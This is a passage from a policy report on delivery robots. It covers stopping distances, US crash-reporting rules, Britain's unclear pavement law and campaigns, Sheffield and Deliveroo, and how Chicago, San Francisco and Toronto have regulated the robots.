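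A DoorDash representative told Salt Lake City officials that Dot can avoid pedestrians who jump out in front of it. At its full speed of 20 mph, this depends on how far away they are. If somebody steps out 5 m ahead, Dot travels 4.5 m before it begins to brake and hits the person at about 19 mph. At 10 mph it would stop in time. Dot therefore needs lower speed limits near pedestrians to be safe, and the danger is greatest where a person steps from between parked cars into a bike lane, where Dot may travel at full speed.

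A robot in traffic also has to predict what drivers will do. Suppose a car overtakes Dot and turns right across the bike lane 10 m ahead. Dot needs 12.5 m to stop, so it has to start braking before the car begins to turn. Its software has to infer the turn from the car's speed, position and turn signal, and each second of warning gives Dot almost 9 m more to stop. A sidewalk robot faces similar problems only at crossings.

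A road vehicle must detect cars at a similar distance to a sidewalk robot at a crossing. If an R2 takes five seconds to turn left across a lane of oncoming traffic, a car at 35 mph covers 78 m during the turn. Starship's robots need to see about as far to cross a two-lane road with a safety margin. But a road vehicle must detect cars at this range throughout the trip, and it cannot retreat to a sidewalk when its software has low confidence.

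Stopping safely after a failure is also harder on a road than on a sidewalk. If a robot stops in a traffic lane, a driver approaching at 35 mph with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds needs about 48 m to stop behind it. Nuro designed the R2 to pull over along a "failsafe trajectory" rather than stop in the lane, which requires backup systems. Dot can stop in a bike lane without blocking cars, but it may leave cyclists no room to pass. A reader of the cyclists' law site that published *Doordash Dot and Polar Labs’ Personal Delivery Device* raised this concern about Arizona's narrow bike lanes.

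### What federal crash reports make public

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report certain crashes. The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), apply if the automated driving system was on within 30 seconds before the crash. A company has five days to report a crash if somebody died or went to the hospital, an airbag opened, a vehicle needed towing, or any vehicle involved struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It must report most other crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage by the 15th of the following month. Companies that fail to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

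Every month, NHTSA publishes the reports it receives under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* in a file that anyone can download. The file lists the company's name, the vehicle's model, the month of the crash, the type of road, what the vehicle hit, and a description of what happened. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the description, the software version, and whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for, which are the details an outsider would most need to judge whether the software was at fault.

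The reports also omit each company's fleet size and mileage, so they aren't enough to calculate a crash rate. Nuro's exemption required it to send its mileage to NHTSA, which would allow a rate to be calculated for the R2. NHTSA estimates that about 110 companies will file about 9,600 reports a year, including those for driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars.

Only companies on NHTSA's list have to report. The April 2025 list includes Nuro, the delivery vehicle makers Udelv and Clevon, and Refraction, which built a robot for bike lanes. Nuro's listed contact was its chief legal and policy officer, James Owens, who had signed the company's 2020 exemption as NHTSA's acting head. DoorDash was not on the list, but it unveiled Dot five months later.

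Whether NHTSA could add DoorDash depends on whether Dot is a motor vehicle, which the order defines as a vehicle that its maker develops "primarily for use on public roads". DoorDash can argue that Dot isn't, because it also uses sidewalks and its top speed is just below NHTSA's low-speed class, which begins above 20 mph. The argument is weaker in Salt Lake City, where DoorDash says Dot travels mostly in bike lanes. State laws that exclude Dot from the definition of a vehicle do not settle the federal question. If NHTSA decides that Dot is not a motor vehicle, DoorDash will be able to run a 350-pound machine at 20 mph beside traffic with no federal crash reporting, as is already the case for sidewalk robots.

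## Robots on British pavements without a law of their own

It is unclear whether American federal law counts DoorDash's Dot as a motor vehicle. British law is similarly unclear about every sidewalk robot, including those that Starship has run commercially since 2018. Parliament has passed no law allowing the robots on pavements, and an act of 1835 may forbid them. Starship nevertheless chose Britain for its first paid service, a year after helping Virginia write a law on sidewalk robots. Britain is therefore a good place to see how much a robot company needs a law in its favor.

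### Milton Keynes and council consent

The London borough of Greenwich hosted a temporary trial of Starship's robots in 2016, according to *How Silicon Valley lobbied to put delivery robots on UK pavements* (Warnes, 2026), an investigation for the news site openDemocracy. The Milton Keynes service began in the suburbs in 2018 and reached the city center in March 2020. Just Eat, Uber Eats, Amazon and the parcel firm DPD have also run or tried robot deliveries in the city, according to *Delivery Robots*, a policy page from Living Streets, a British walking charity that opposes the robots.

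Starship agreed terms with the councils in Milton Keynes and Northampton before sending robots there, and did the same in its British trial towns, the Science Museum Group notes. These agreements took the place of a permit. A council knows which sidewalks are narrow or crowded, and once it has agreed to a service it is less likely to complain about it. But a council cannot set aside an Act of Parliament, so its consent did not settle whether the robots were legal.

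### Carriages and motor vehicles

The Highways Act 1835 prohibits driving "carriages" on footways, the legal term for pavements. Parliament passed it half a century before the first cars, and it does not make clear whether a knee-high electric robot is a carriage.

Transport ministers have leaned toward the view that the robots are vehicles. In Browne (2024), a letter to an MP, a transport minister in the previous government wrote that the legal definition of a road includes the pavement, and that the department saw "no reason" to exclude such robots from the class of mechanically propelled vehicles designed for roads. In Hendy (2025), also a letter, the rail minister, Lord Hendy, wrote that the robots were "likely to fall within the legal definition of a mechanically propelled vehicle". He added that if their makers also meant them for use on roads, they were motor vehicles, and motor vehicle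 law would apply to them on the sidewalk. Both ministers left the decision to the courts, and Hendy noted that no court had yet considered the question.

If the ministers are right, the 1835 Act bars the robots from the sidewalk, and motor vehicle law imposes requirements, such as registration and compulsory insurance, that were not designed for a 36 kg machine. The Automated Vehicles Bill, which Parliament was debating in 2024, did not solve these problems. Browne explained that a vehicle could qualify as self-driving only if it was already lawful as a motor vehicle. A sidewalk robot could hardly meet that condition while the law barred it from the sidewalk.

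Virginia avoided this problem by excluding delivery robots from its definition of a vehicle. Parliament made a similar exception in the Chronically Sick and Disabled Persons Act 1970, which let powered wheelchairs use footways. British delivery robots usually keep to the same 4 mph limit. A robot exemption would therefore depart less from tradition than opponents suggest, although Parliament made the earlier exception for people who cannot get around without a powered wheelchair.

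The question has probably stayed out of court because few people had both a reason and the means to bring a case. Councils had often agreed to the robots, and the police had little to gain from prosecuting the owner of a slow machine carrying groceries.

### What ministers said in 2026

In *Delivery Services*, a written answer to the House of Lords on April 14, Hendy (2026) confirmed that Britain had no specific legislation for delivery robots. The government planned a new legal category, the "Low-speed Zero Emission Vehicle", which could cover them. It would legislate "when parliamentary time allows", without committing to a date. Hendy added that local leaders should control where robots run. A separate bill on English devolution, introduced in July 2025, contained powers to require licenses for them. Two weeks later, the junior transport minister Simon Lightwood gave the House of Commons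 much the same answer and acknowledged that some towns already had robots (Lightwood, 2026).

In May the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, announced a second route. The Regulating for Growth Bill would create regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which the government suspends or relaxes rules for approved companies. *King’s Speech*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that the government expected to introduce the bill in the coming months.

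Lightwood still relied on the low-speed category in his next answer. On May 21, Lightwood (2026) told an MP in *Delivery Services* that the government had no involvement in "any pavement delivery robot operations in the UK" and had not approved any. He also conceded that the law did not give businesses the certainty they needed to invest. Starship had been in Milton Keynes for eight years, so ministers were disclaiming responsibility for a service they had long allowed.

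By July the government had turned to the sandbox. On July 7 Lightwood said that trials under the new bill would help create "a clear, lawful route to market", Business Matters reported in *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026). He also said that existing robots ran "in partnership with the relevant local authority" and that local leaders would decide whether to hold a trial.

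An MP then asked what assessment the Department for Transport had made of the robots' effects on disabled people, including wheelchair users and people with guide dogs. The department answered on July 15, in *Delivery Services* (2026), that the trial would examine these effects and that no permanent regulations would come into force without "detailed public consultation". In 2024 Browne had promised research on the same subject, to start within a year and take six to nine months. It should have ended by early 2026, but the July answer cited no findings from it.

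*Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), UK government guidance for businesses published that month, explains the procedure. The government first identifies the law that is blocking a product and legislates for a particular sandbox. Companies apply, agree safeguards and test their product for a limited time, during which officials can pause or stop the trial. If the evidence is good, the government can propose making the change permanent.

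On September 7 the chancellor, John Healey, said the powers would be ready to use in 2027, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) listed delivery robots among the possible uses. In the same announcement, the Treasury told ministers that public consultations "are not always required". This does not cancel the July promise to consult on robots, but it makes it less dependable.

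By early December 2026 the government did not appear to have introduced the bill in Parliament. If it becomes law in mid-2027, ministers might then take six months to set up a robot sandbox, a year to run the trial and another year to evaluate it, consult and legislate. These durations are guesses, but they would put a permanent law at the end of 2029, more than eleven years after the robots began paid deliveries in Milton Keynes.

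### The Living Streets campaign

Living Streets opened its Pavement Overload campaign on June 26 with a letter to the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander. Its chief executive, Catherine Woodhead, asked the government in *Delivery robots on UK pavements, the legal framework* (2026) to name the statute under which the robots operated or admit that they were unlawful. Lightwood had avoided this fair question when answering in May.

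Woodhead also wrote that white canes and guide dogs do not reliably detect the robots, and that a robot can block the path of a wheelchair user who has no curb ramp nearby. Disability campaigners supported her. Navi Sunnia of Transport for All, a disabled people's group, said that a robot can "stop without warning" or leave too little room to pass, according to Road Safety GB's *Living Streets raises concerns over delivery robots operating on UK pavements* (2026). Stopping is the robots' main safety measure, so companies can't easily eliminate this problem.

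The letter was equally critical of how the robots had arrived. Woodhead believed that Starship starts work before rules exist because a technology is harder to remove once it is on the streets. She worried that a consultation held after the robots were in place would legitimize them. Starship had offered to build a new fleet in Britain, with 555 jobs by 2035, if the government clarified the law. That is a modest number in a country with hundreds of thousands of couriers, and the robots would take some of the couriers' work.

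In early October the charity called for an outright ban and for all robot deliveries to stop until the matter had been debated. Its spokesperson said the government was "losing control of our pavements". It counted robots running in seven places: Leeds, Barnsley, Milton Keynes, Sunderland, Reading, Bristol and Cambridge.

Living Streets cited a YouGov poll in which 60% of people in the UK said delivery robots should not be on pavements, and four in five thought they could cause problems for blind people and those with mobility difficulties. Business Matters noted that the charity gave neither the sample size nor the dates. *My pavements are not for sale*, the charity's appeal to councils, repeats the four-in-five figure but puts opposition at "half of Britons". The two figures for opposition may come from different polls or questions. If YouGov asked a typical 2,000 people each time, chance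 alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points. The poll is decent evidence that many people dislike the idea, but weak evidence of how many.

Most of those people have probably never shared a sidewalk with a robot. Miki Kuusi, the chief executive of the delivery app Deliveroo, has said that concerns come easily "on paper in theory" but that robots blend in once people see them at work. A poll comparing Milton Keynes with a similar town without robots would test his claim, but neither the companies nor the charity seems to have published one.

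Starship defends its use of sidewalks on environmental grounds. It told Warnes that moving a two-pound meal in a two-tonne car makes little sense, and that sidewalks lead straight to front doors, so a robot needs no parking space. The argument holds only where a car would otherwise make the trip.

Starship's dispute with the charity Living Streets escalated in the fall, when the charity published a video of a robot colliding with Emily Green, an 18-year-old wheelchair user. Starship accused the charity of "selectively editing" the video and threatened to report it to its regulator. According to Green, Starship claims that she moved into the robot's path. She replied that curb ramps are there for wheelchair users and that she cannot choose to avoid them. Virginia's law would make the dispute easier to settle because it requires robots to yield to pedestrians. Britain has no such rule written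 for robots, so the two sides are arguing over the footage.

Warnes also describes years of lobbying. Lisa Johnson, Starship's head of public affairs, who has close personal ties to senior Labour figures, told Warnes she had raised the 1835 Act once or twice a day for four years. Government emails that openDemocracy obtained under freedom of information law show a series of meetings with senior officials. Lobbying for legal clarity is not improper, and ministers had their own reasons to want the industry to grow. But Starship has had far more access to government than the pedestrians who would share the pavement with its robots.

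### Sheffield

Starship and Uber Eats launched robot deliveries to 50,000 households in Sheffield on March 24, 2026, along with a national competition to write a tune for the robots to play, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Uber Eats and Starship delivery robots arrive in Sheffield*. Residents of Meersbrook, a southern suburb, had already noticed the robots. Sheffield Tribune's *Robot wars are raging in Meersbrook* describes a three-second video of one posted in a group chat on March 19. The first reply asked whether the person filming had pushed it over, and the second was "Kick it to death."

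Some people snapped off the flags that make the robots visible, wrote "off our street" on them and put traffic cones behind some to stop them moving. A local business owner found it sinister that a private company's robots were patrolling the streets with so many cameras, and others worried about jobs.

According to the Living Streets letter, Starship set up its robot hub at a scout hut without notifying residents, local councillors, or Sheffield council's transport and planning officers. The council's electoral manager found the hub by accident while checking the building, which was also a polling station, and the council then opened a planning enforcement investigation. The charity relied partly on residents for this account. If it is accurate, it contradicts Lightwood's assurance in July, while the Sheffield trial was still running, that robots ran in partnership with local authorities.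 It also shows how few tools councils have, since Sheffield had no power to license the robots and its officials investigated the building instead.

In August, five months after the launch, Starship withdrew the robots. The company said the pilot had ended and that it would review the results before deciding whether to return, according to Retail Gazette's *Starship Technologies delivery robots pulled from Sheffield after five-month trial* (2026). Retail Systems' *Starship Technologies ‘pulls delivery robots’ from Sheffield after 5 months*, citing the Sheffield Star, linked the withdrawal to the vandalism, though it said the number of damaged robots was small. Starship called the vandalism disappointing but denied that it had influenced the decision, according to the Russian technology site iXBT, citing Silicon UK.

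Starship's account is plausible. The Sheffield Tribune was already calling the service a trial in the spring, and the vandalism began about a week after the launch, so the company put up with it for months. It also kept its robots in other British cities. But companies don't usually remove a service that is going well while they study the results, and Starship does not appear to have published any results. Weak demand, the planning investigation and hostile neighbors could each have made Sheffield less attractive than other cities.

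Even petty vandalism can be expensive. If it caused a second $74 repair per robot each month, the earlier estimate of the cost per delivery would rise by roughly a dollar, more than a quarter of the saving that Starship claims over a courier.

### Deliveroo and Coco

Despite the Sheffield withdrawal, Deliveroo, which DoorDash bought in 2025, announced in early October that it would use Coco's robots for takeaway and grocery orders. Deliveries would start in London's Canary Wharf within weeks, followed by Milton Keynes, Leeds, Stockton-on-Tees and Nottingham. Business Matters reported that councils in all five places allow robot deliveries, and that Deliveroo was in talks with more councils and with the transport department. Deliveroo expects human riders to remain involved in most orders, according to TechRadar's *Deliveroo says its first robot deliveries will hit 5 UK cities soon*, which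 also reported that the maker of a GPS app for blind people had called the robots a "major step forward" for safety. Disabled people's organizations therefore disagree about the robots, although praise in a company's announcement is weaker evidence than criticism from a group with nothing to sell.

| | Milton Keynes | Sheffield | Deliveroo's five areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot company | Starship | Starship | Coco |
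| Start | 2018 | March 2026 | First deliveries due in fall 2026 |
| Local permission | Terms agreed with the council in advance | Disputed | Councils allow robots |
| National approval | None | None | None |
| Status in late 2026 | Running | Withdrawn in August, under review | Planned expansion from Canary Wharf |

Coco's arrival matters because Starship can no longer count on having the legal gray area to itself. The unclear law protects early companies no better than it protects pedestrians. Starship had eight years to build relationships with British councils, but a competitor could still enter Milton Keynes without a license because none existed.

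### Low friction or a deferred cost

The unclear law suited a small fleet. Starship filed no national application, waited for no test and needed only willing councils. It also helped that nobody enforced an old prohibition that might apply. The robots reached customers without a law permitting them, which weakens the claim that favorable legislation made the early start possible.

Growth has been slow. After eight years, robots were in seven British towns and cities, while Starship alone has more than 800 robots in Finland. The law is unlikely to be the only reason, since British councils, sidewalks and grocers differ too. But both Starship and the government say that legal uncertainty holds back investment, and Starship has made its British factory conditional on a change in the law. A company is more willing to risk a few dozen robots than a factory on a lenient reading of the 1835 Act.

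The companies have also left the question of liability for later. If a robot in Leeds made a bus brake as hard as the one in Tallinn did, injured passengers might have to argue about whether the robot was a motor vehicle before they knew which insurance rules applied. A court would then make its first ruling on the robots' status in an injury case, which is probably the worst setting for the industry. A ruling that the robots were carriages would put every fleet in England at risk, including those that councils had welcomed.

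The sandbox could force a decision sooner. It suspends laws for approved companies, so if ministers suspend the 1835 Act for a robot trial, they will imply that the act applies to robots outside the trial. Starship and Coco would then have to either join the trial and accept its conditions or keep operating in towns like Milton Keynes with a much weaker claim that the law is unclear.

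## How Chicago, San Francisco and Toronto have responded

Chicago already has a supervised trial of delivery robots similar to the one Britain plans. Two companies run robots there on terms that city officials set, and the program ends in May 2027 unless the City Council acts. San Francisco allowed only a handful of robots, each with an employee close by, and Toronto banned delivery robots.

### Chicago's 2022 permit

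Chicago's City Council approved a pilot program for personal delivery devices in September 2022. The ordinance let the robots use sidewalks and crosswalks, but only with a permit and within zones set by the permit rules, according to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* (2022). The Department of Transportation and the Department of Business Affairs and Consumer Protection run the program together. The council left the detailed terms to them, so they can tighten a rule without a new vote.

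The companies hold an Emerging Business Permit, which Chicago gives to businesses that fit no existing license. City code reserves it for activities whose risks to the public call for "more intense regulation" than an ordinary license provides (McDevitt, 2025, *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit*). The permit lasts two years and is not meant to be renewed.

In its announcement, Chicago listed Pittsburgh among the places where such programs had "rolled out successfully", although Kiwibot had made only four real deliveries there before giving up. Researchers who spoke to Grocery Dive concluded that the robots were not ready for permanent programs and needed more pilots, which supports Chicago's choice of a temporary permit. The business commissioner, Kenneth Meyer, expected to assess the pilot halfway through and decide whether to change the rest of it.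 The city does not seem to have published an assessment.

Delivery robots did not arrive in Chicago until more than two years after the vote. Coco launched in December 2024 in the West Loop, River West and Fulton Market, restaurant districts just west of downtown, according to Axios' *Coco the food delivery robot is now in Chicago* (2024). Its permit was due to expire at the end of May 2025, which suggests that the two-year period began around May 2023 and that three-quarters of it had passed before Coco's first delivery.

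Alderman Walter Burnett, whose ward was one of the first with robots, proposed renewing the permit for two more years. The department said Coco and the city needed more time to test the business. Burnett's ordinance also let the robots carry advertising for other companies, which has become an important source of income for Serve. The ordinance reached the full council on May 21, 2025, according to Chicago City Council's *Summary of Reports of the Committee on License and Consumer Protection* (2025). The council evidently passed it, since the pilot now ends two years after the original date.

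Coco had a good reason to ask for the extension, because six months of deliveries is a short trial. But although the permit was labeled "non-renewable," an ordinary vote was enough to renew it before most residents had seen a robot.

### How many robots

Serve arrived in Chicago in September 2025 with 50 robots in 14 neighborhoods on the North and West Sides. By February 2026 Coco also had 50, mostly in and around downtown, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026). A month later Serve was sending out about 75 a day, according to WBEZ's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026), so the usual citywide figure of 100 may be somewhat low.

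A person watches each Coco robot at all times, while Serve's robots largely drive themselves and people step in when necessary. Both companies told CBS News (*Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*) that their robots go no faster than 5 mph (8 km/h) in Chicago, less than half the top speed of Serve's newest model.

A hundred robots is very few for a city of 2.7 million people, but residents have been reacting partly to the prospect of more. In a February interview on Connecticut Public (2026), Ainsley Harris, who lives in Lincoln Park on Chicago's North Side, pointed to the thousands of robots that Coco plans and the thousands that Serve has already built.

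### The petition and its incident reports

Josh Robertson, another Lincoln Park resident, welcomed the robots until one came toward his family on the sidewalk and they stepped out of its way. In the summer of 2025 he started a petition asking the city to pause the pilot until it had published its findings on safety and disabled access, held a public hearing and set clear rules. By December 8 more than 2,350 people had signed and over 350 had described incidents, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots*. By mid-February the petition had 3,400 signatures and about 850 incident reports.

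The petition's count is more than a hundred times higher than the companies' own. Coco and Serve reported only a handful of safety incidents for 2025 over nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, a reprint from the Chicago Tribune. Companies must tell the city about injuries, and the two departments review monthly reports from each company.

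Much of the gap comes from what each side counts. The most common complaint on Robertson's form is obstruction, such as a robot stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk. A company has no reason to record that as a safety incident, because the robot stops to stay safe. Some of the company reports are about harm to the robots. Coco recovered a robot from a canal in July 2025, and people flipped over three of Serve's that December.

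Robertson's form is good evidence of the kinds of trouble people have with the robots, including people who use wheelchairs, walkers or crutches. It can't be used to estimate how often these problems happen, because nearly everyone who fills it in has come to sign a petition against the robots, nobody checks the reports, and several people may describe the same incident. The form received about 500 reports between early December and mid-February, more than in all the previous months combined. Snow may have contributed to the increase by narrowing the sidewalks, but news coverage was also bringing in new signers, who could report incidents from months earlier. On the other hand, the form misses anyone who encountered a robot but never heard of the petition.

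The companies' figures have a different weakness, because 30,000 miles is too short to reveal rare accidents. Even if the robots seriously injured one person every 100,000 miles on average, there would be a 74% chance of seeing no such injury in 30,000 miles.

At least one person was hurt. Anthony Jonas told CBS News that he turned a corner, stumbled over a robot, hit his eyelid on its visibility flag and needed stitches. The Tribune described a 33-year-old who tripped over a Serve robot while running for a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot, which may be the same accident. Serve said the person "simply walked away" with no visible marks, but it later processed a claim. A robot's low kinetic energy does little to protect someone who trips over it.

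In December 2025 Chicago added robots to 311, its line for complaints and service requests. The city now has a count of reports that neither the companies nor the petitioners control, though it also depends on who calls.

### One ward refuses

Coco and Serve wanted to expand across Chicago's 1st Ward, northwest of downtown. Its alderman, Daniel La Spata, held an online meeting with both companies on February 2, 2026, and surveyed residents. Eight days later he announced in a newsletter that 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed with expansion and that neither company would expand there (La Spata (2026), in *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward*). He let Coco keep the small area it already served.

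La Spata received hundreds of survey responses. Because people who dislike a proposal are more likely to respond, the share of opponents in the ward is probably lower than the survey found, but it would have to be much lower to change the result. In the 34th Ward, where Coco had been operating for a year, Alderman Bill Conway told Axios in December 2025 that he had received only a handful of questions. People may get used to the robots, as the companies argue, but it may also be that the 34th Ward's sidewalks have more room, or that Conway had not sent out a survey.

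La Spata accepted that deliveries by car cause congestion, and said the city should find other small vehicles to make them. In the same newsletter he promoted an ordinance to send parking officers after cars that block crosswalks, bike lanes and bus lanes, so he did not see robots as the only obstacle to pedestrians.

### Two bus shelters in three days

On March 22, 2026, a Serve robot drove through the glass side of a bus shelter in West Town. Two days later, a Coco robot broke the glass in a shelter on North Avenue. Nobody was hurt. The companies were responsible for the repair costs, and a contractor had replaced the glass in both shelters by the next morning.

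The two crashes had different causes. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said three of the robot's sensors failed to detect the glass at the same time, according to GRASP Lab. Serve uses several sensors so that one will catch what another misses, but clean glass lets light through, so cameras and lidar can both miss it. Rain similarly caused lidar errors on Amazon's drones. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, is working on an ultrasonic sensor for this problem because sound does not pass through glass. Starship's robots already carry ultrasonic sensors.

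Coco's crash happened when a remote operator, trying to get around a post in poor light, mistakenly steered the robot through the shelter. Carl Hansen, Coco's head of government relations and safety, said the sensors had not malfunctioned. Constant human supervision therefore did not prevent the same kind of accident that Serve's software had caused two days earlier, because clear glass is hard to detect both for the robot and for a person watching its video feed.

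Hansen said it was Coco's first collision of this kind in more than a million miles. Vijay Kumar, the university's dean of engineering, offered an explanation for two such rare crashes in three days. Dirt and snow make a shelter's glass easier to see in winter, and rain can wash it clear. If he is right, the shelters had been visible to the robots for months and then stopped being visible in the same week.

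Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. With the half-second delay and firm braking used in earlier estimates, a robot needs 1.6 m to stop from 5 mph and 0.7 m from half that speed. Halving the speed also cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. But slowing down does not help the robot detect the glass. Shelters don't move, so it would be safer to mark them on the robot's map as solid objects, whatever the sensors detect. Coco told its operators never to drive through a shelter, even if the way looks clear.

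Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was "serving its purpose" by letting the city see what worked and what needed improvement. Kyle Lucas of Better Streets Chicago, a pedestrian group, said the robots "should be sent packing". Johnson has a point, since the crashes, which broke two panes of glass, revealed a fault that both companies then tried to correct. Robertson replied that somebody could have been standing behind the glass.

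### The cluster in Lincoln Park

On August 31, 2026, a woman out running filmed a group of Coco robots blocking a Chicago sidewalk. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), Coco apologized and blamed a "deployment error" that had made several robots change route at once as they left their station for the day. The video spread widely, and CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) includes residents' complaints about blocked sidewalks.

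This problem grows with the size of the fleet. Every robot may have been driving correctly, but one dispatching mistake sent them all to the same place. Limiting only the total number of robots in a city does not prevent this, because ten robots that are harmless when spread over a neighborhood can make a single block impassable. Coco could avoid the problem by limiting how many robots its software sends down a street at once, and Chicago could make that a condition of the permit.

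### The lawsuits over faces and hands

Two Chicago customers sued the companies on October 9, 2026, under Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act. The 2008 law requires a company to give written notice and get written consent before it collects scans of a person's face or hand geometry. Mitchell Breidinger, who received a DoorDash order from a Coco robot, and Barry Schain, who received three Uber Eats orders from Serve robots, say nobody told them the robots collected such data.

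According to Oberoi in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers’ hands and face*, the complaints allege that when customers collect their food, cameras and lidar measure their faces and hands in three dimensions. They also allege that Coco shares robot data with OpenAI for training AI, and that Serve licenses video and lidar data to other firms. Both companies deny breaking the law. Coco says it has never collected biometric data in Chicago, while Serve says only that its systems are not designed to identify people or create biometric profiles.

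The cases will probably depend on what counts as a scan of face geometry. The robots navigate by camera, so they film people, and lidar records the shape of whatever is in front of it. But a recording that software could use to measure a face is not itself a measurement, so the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies, or the firms that received their data, measured faces.

The plaintiffs are seeking $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, and they want the cases to cover everyone affected. If 10,000 people qualified (a guess), even the lower amount would total $10 million, compared with the $12 million in revenue that Serve expects for 2026.

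The complaints also claim that the robots scan passersby. This problem would be much harder for the companies to fix, because they can ask customers for consent in the app before an order but cannot get a signature from everyone a robot passes on the sidewalk.

### The South Side, and no vote yet

Serve still expanded in early December 2026, starting deliveries in Greater Grand Crossing, Chatham and West Chesterfield, where more than 48,000 people live, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). As of February, neither company had served the South Side. The expansion could help Serve politically, because it can now show the council that the robots are not only for wealthier neighborhoods in the north. Residents of the new areas will have had the robots for less than six months when the pilot is due to end.

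The council does not appear to have voted on the pilot's future by early December. It could let the program lapse, extend it again, as in 2025, or write a permanent license.

### San Francisco

San Francisco acted much earlier, when robots were still rare. In 2017 Norman Yee, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, proposed a complete ban because he thought sidewalks should be for people, especially older and disabled residents. In December the board voted instead to cap the robots at three per company and nine citywide, limit them to 3 mph, and confine them mostly to industrial districts with wide sidewalks.

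San Francisco's permits were only for testing, and their rules did not let companies put robots in service. San Francisco Public Works requires an operator to stay within 30 feet (9 m) of the robot and forbids tests on the streets where the city's serious traffic injuries are concentrated. Even if each of the nine robots had made ten deliveries a day, the city would have had only 90 a day, each with an employee alongside.

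San Francisco issued its first permit in 2019 to Postmates, Serve's former parent, but Serve built its business in Los Angeles. San Francisco still seems to treat the robots as experiments, while Fremont, across the bay, has since given DoorDash's Dot a permit that allows a larger fleet. San Francisco's rules prevented almost all sidewalk blockages but kept the city from learning much, because nine robots in industrial districts meet few pedestrians and an attendant would move a stuck robot before it became an obstacle.

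### Toronto

Toronto's council banned delivery robots from sidewalks and bike lanes in December 2021. Disabled residents had warned that robots could trip or block people who could not see them or easily step aside. A local startup, Tiny Mile, had been delivering meals downtown with small pink robots. The council meant the ban to last until the province of Ontario set up its own trial, which the city could then decide whether to join. Toronto does not appear to have lifted the ban.

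Toronto's ban now looks less harmful than robot companies might have predicted. Camron Bridgford, a consultant who worked on a four-city robot pilot in 2021, said in Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) that robots have since become smaller and slower. If Toronto allowed them today, it would get better machines and could copy the rules of cities that had tried them. But it missed the chance to learn how the robots perform in its winters and on its sidewalks, and its residents went without a service some would have used. Vancouver has since begun a pilot.

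### The tools cities have used

Cities can decide how many robots to allow, where they can go, what the companies must pay and disclose, and how long the permission lasts, but only where the state lets them. A city in West Virginia, for example, could not copy Chicago's zones.

| Tool | Example | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | San Francisco: nine robots in the city | Total number on the sidewalks | Crowding on one block |
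| Zone | Chicago: areas set by permit rules | Which neighborhoods take part | How robots behave there |
| Attendant | San Francisco: operator within 30 feet | Stuck robots and poor judgment | Nothing much, but it rules out a business |
| Fee | Los Angeles: set in each permit | Who pays for oversight | Safety, unless the fee rises with incidents |
| Data sharing | Chicago: monthly company reports | What officials know | What the public knows |
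| Expiry date | Chicago: May 2027 | Who has to win a vote | Whether the council extends it |
| Ward veto | Chicago's 1st Ward | Expansion against local opinion | Robots already there |
| Ban | Toronto, 2021 | Everything | Whether the robots would have worked |

Fees have been less important so far than the other measures. Los Angeles requires a permit with insurance and fees, and Next City reports that Washington, D.C. and West Hollywood are working with robot companies on new revenue and on tracking sidewalk defects. An illustrative charge of $1 per robot per day would bring Chicago about $36,500 a year from 100 robots, enough to pay for a few curb ramps or part of one inspector's salary. At 2.3 deliveries per robot per day, it would add 43 cents to the cost of each delivery.

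Coco and another operator, Robot.com, are investing in tools that use their robots to find broken or impassable sidewalks. This data is useful to a city and makes the companies look good. Data on collisions, blocked wheelchairs and how often remote operators took over would be more useful to a city in deciding whether to keep the robots. Companies have less reason to share that data, so permits have to require it.

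Rules can also be more precise than a cap or a zone. LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules & Guidelines* (2021), from Los Angeles' transportation department, distinguishes robots that stand idle for up to an hour from those parked for longer, a difference inspectors can check by timing the robot. The most common complaint in Chicago is that robots stand in the way, so limiting how long they may stand in a narrow passage would be more useful than lowering the speed limit.

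An expiry date means the companies must win support to stay. Chicago's robots have to leave unless a majority votes to extend their permission, whereas Virginia's can stay unless a majority votes to change the law. But the companies will have invested more by the time the permission expires, and councils find it easier to extend a service that customers use than to approve a new one.

When one Chicago ward refuses delivery robots, it cuts into the delivery areas of restaurants in the wards around it. The city's 50 wards average about 4.6 square miles (12 km²), about the same area that a robot covers within 2 km of a restaurant. If several neighboring wards refused, the rest might not have enough orders to keep the robots busy. Ward vetoes respect local opinion, but enough of them could end the service without a council decision.

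### Fewer car trips, or a risk for everyone else

Serve says its robots replace two-ton cars, which it claims make about 90% of last-mile deliveries. Alex Nelson, who manages its Chicago fleet, told WBEZ that a burrito not delivered by robot will arrive in a car or truck.

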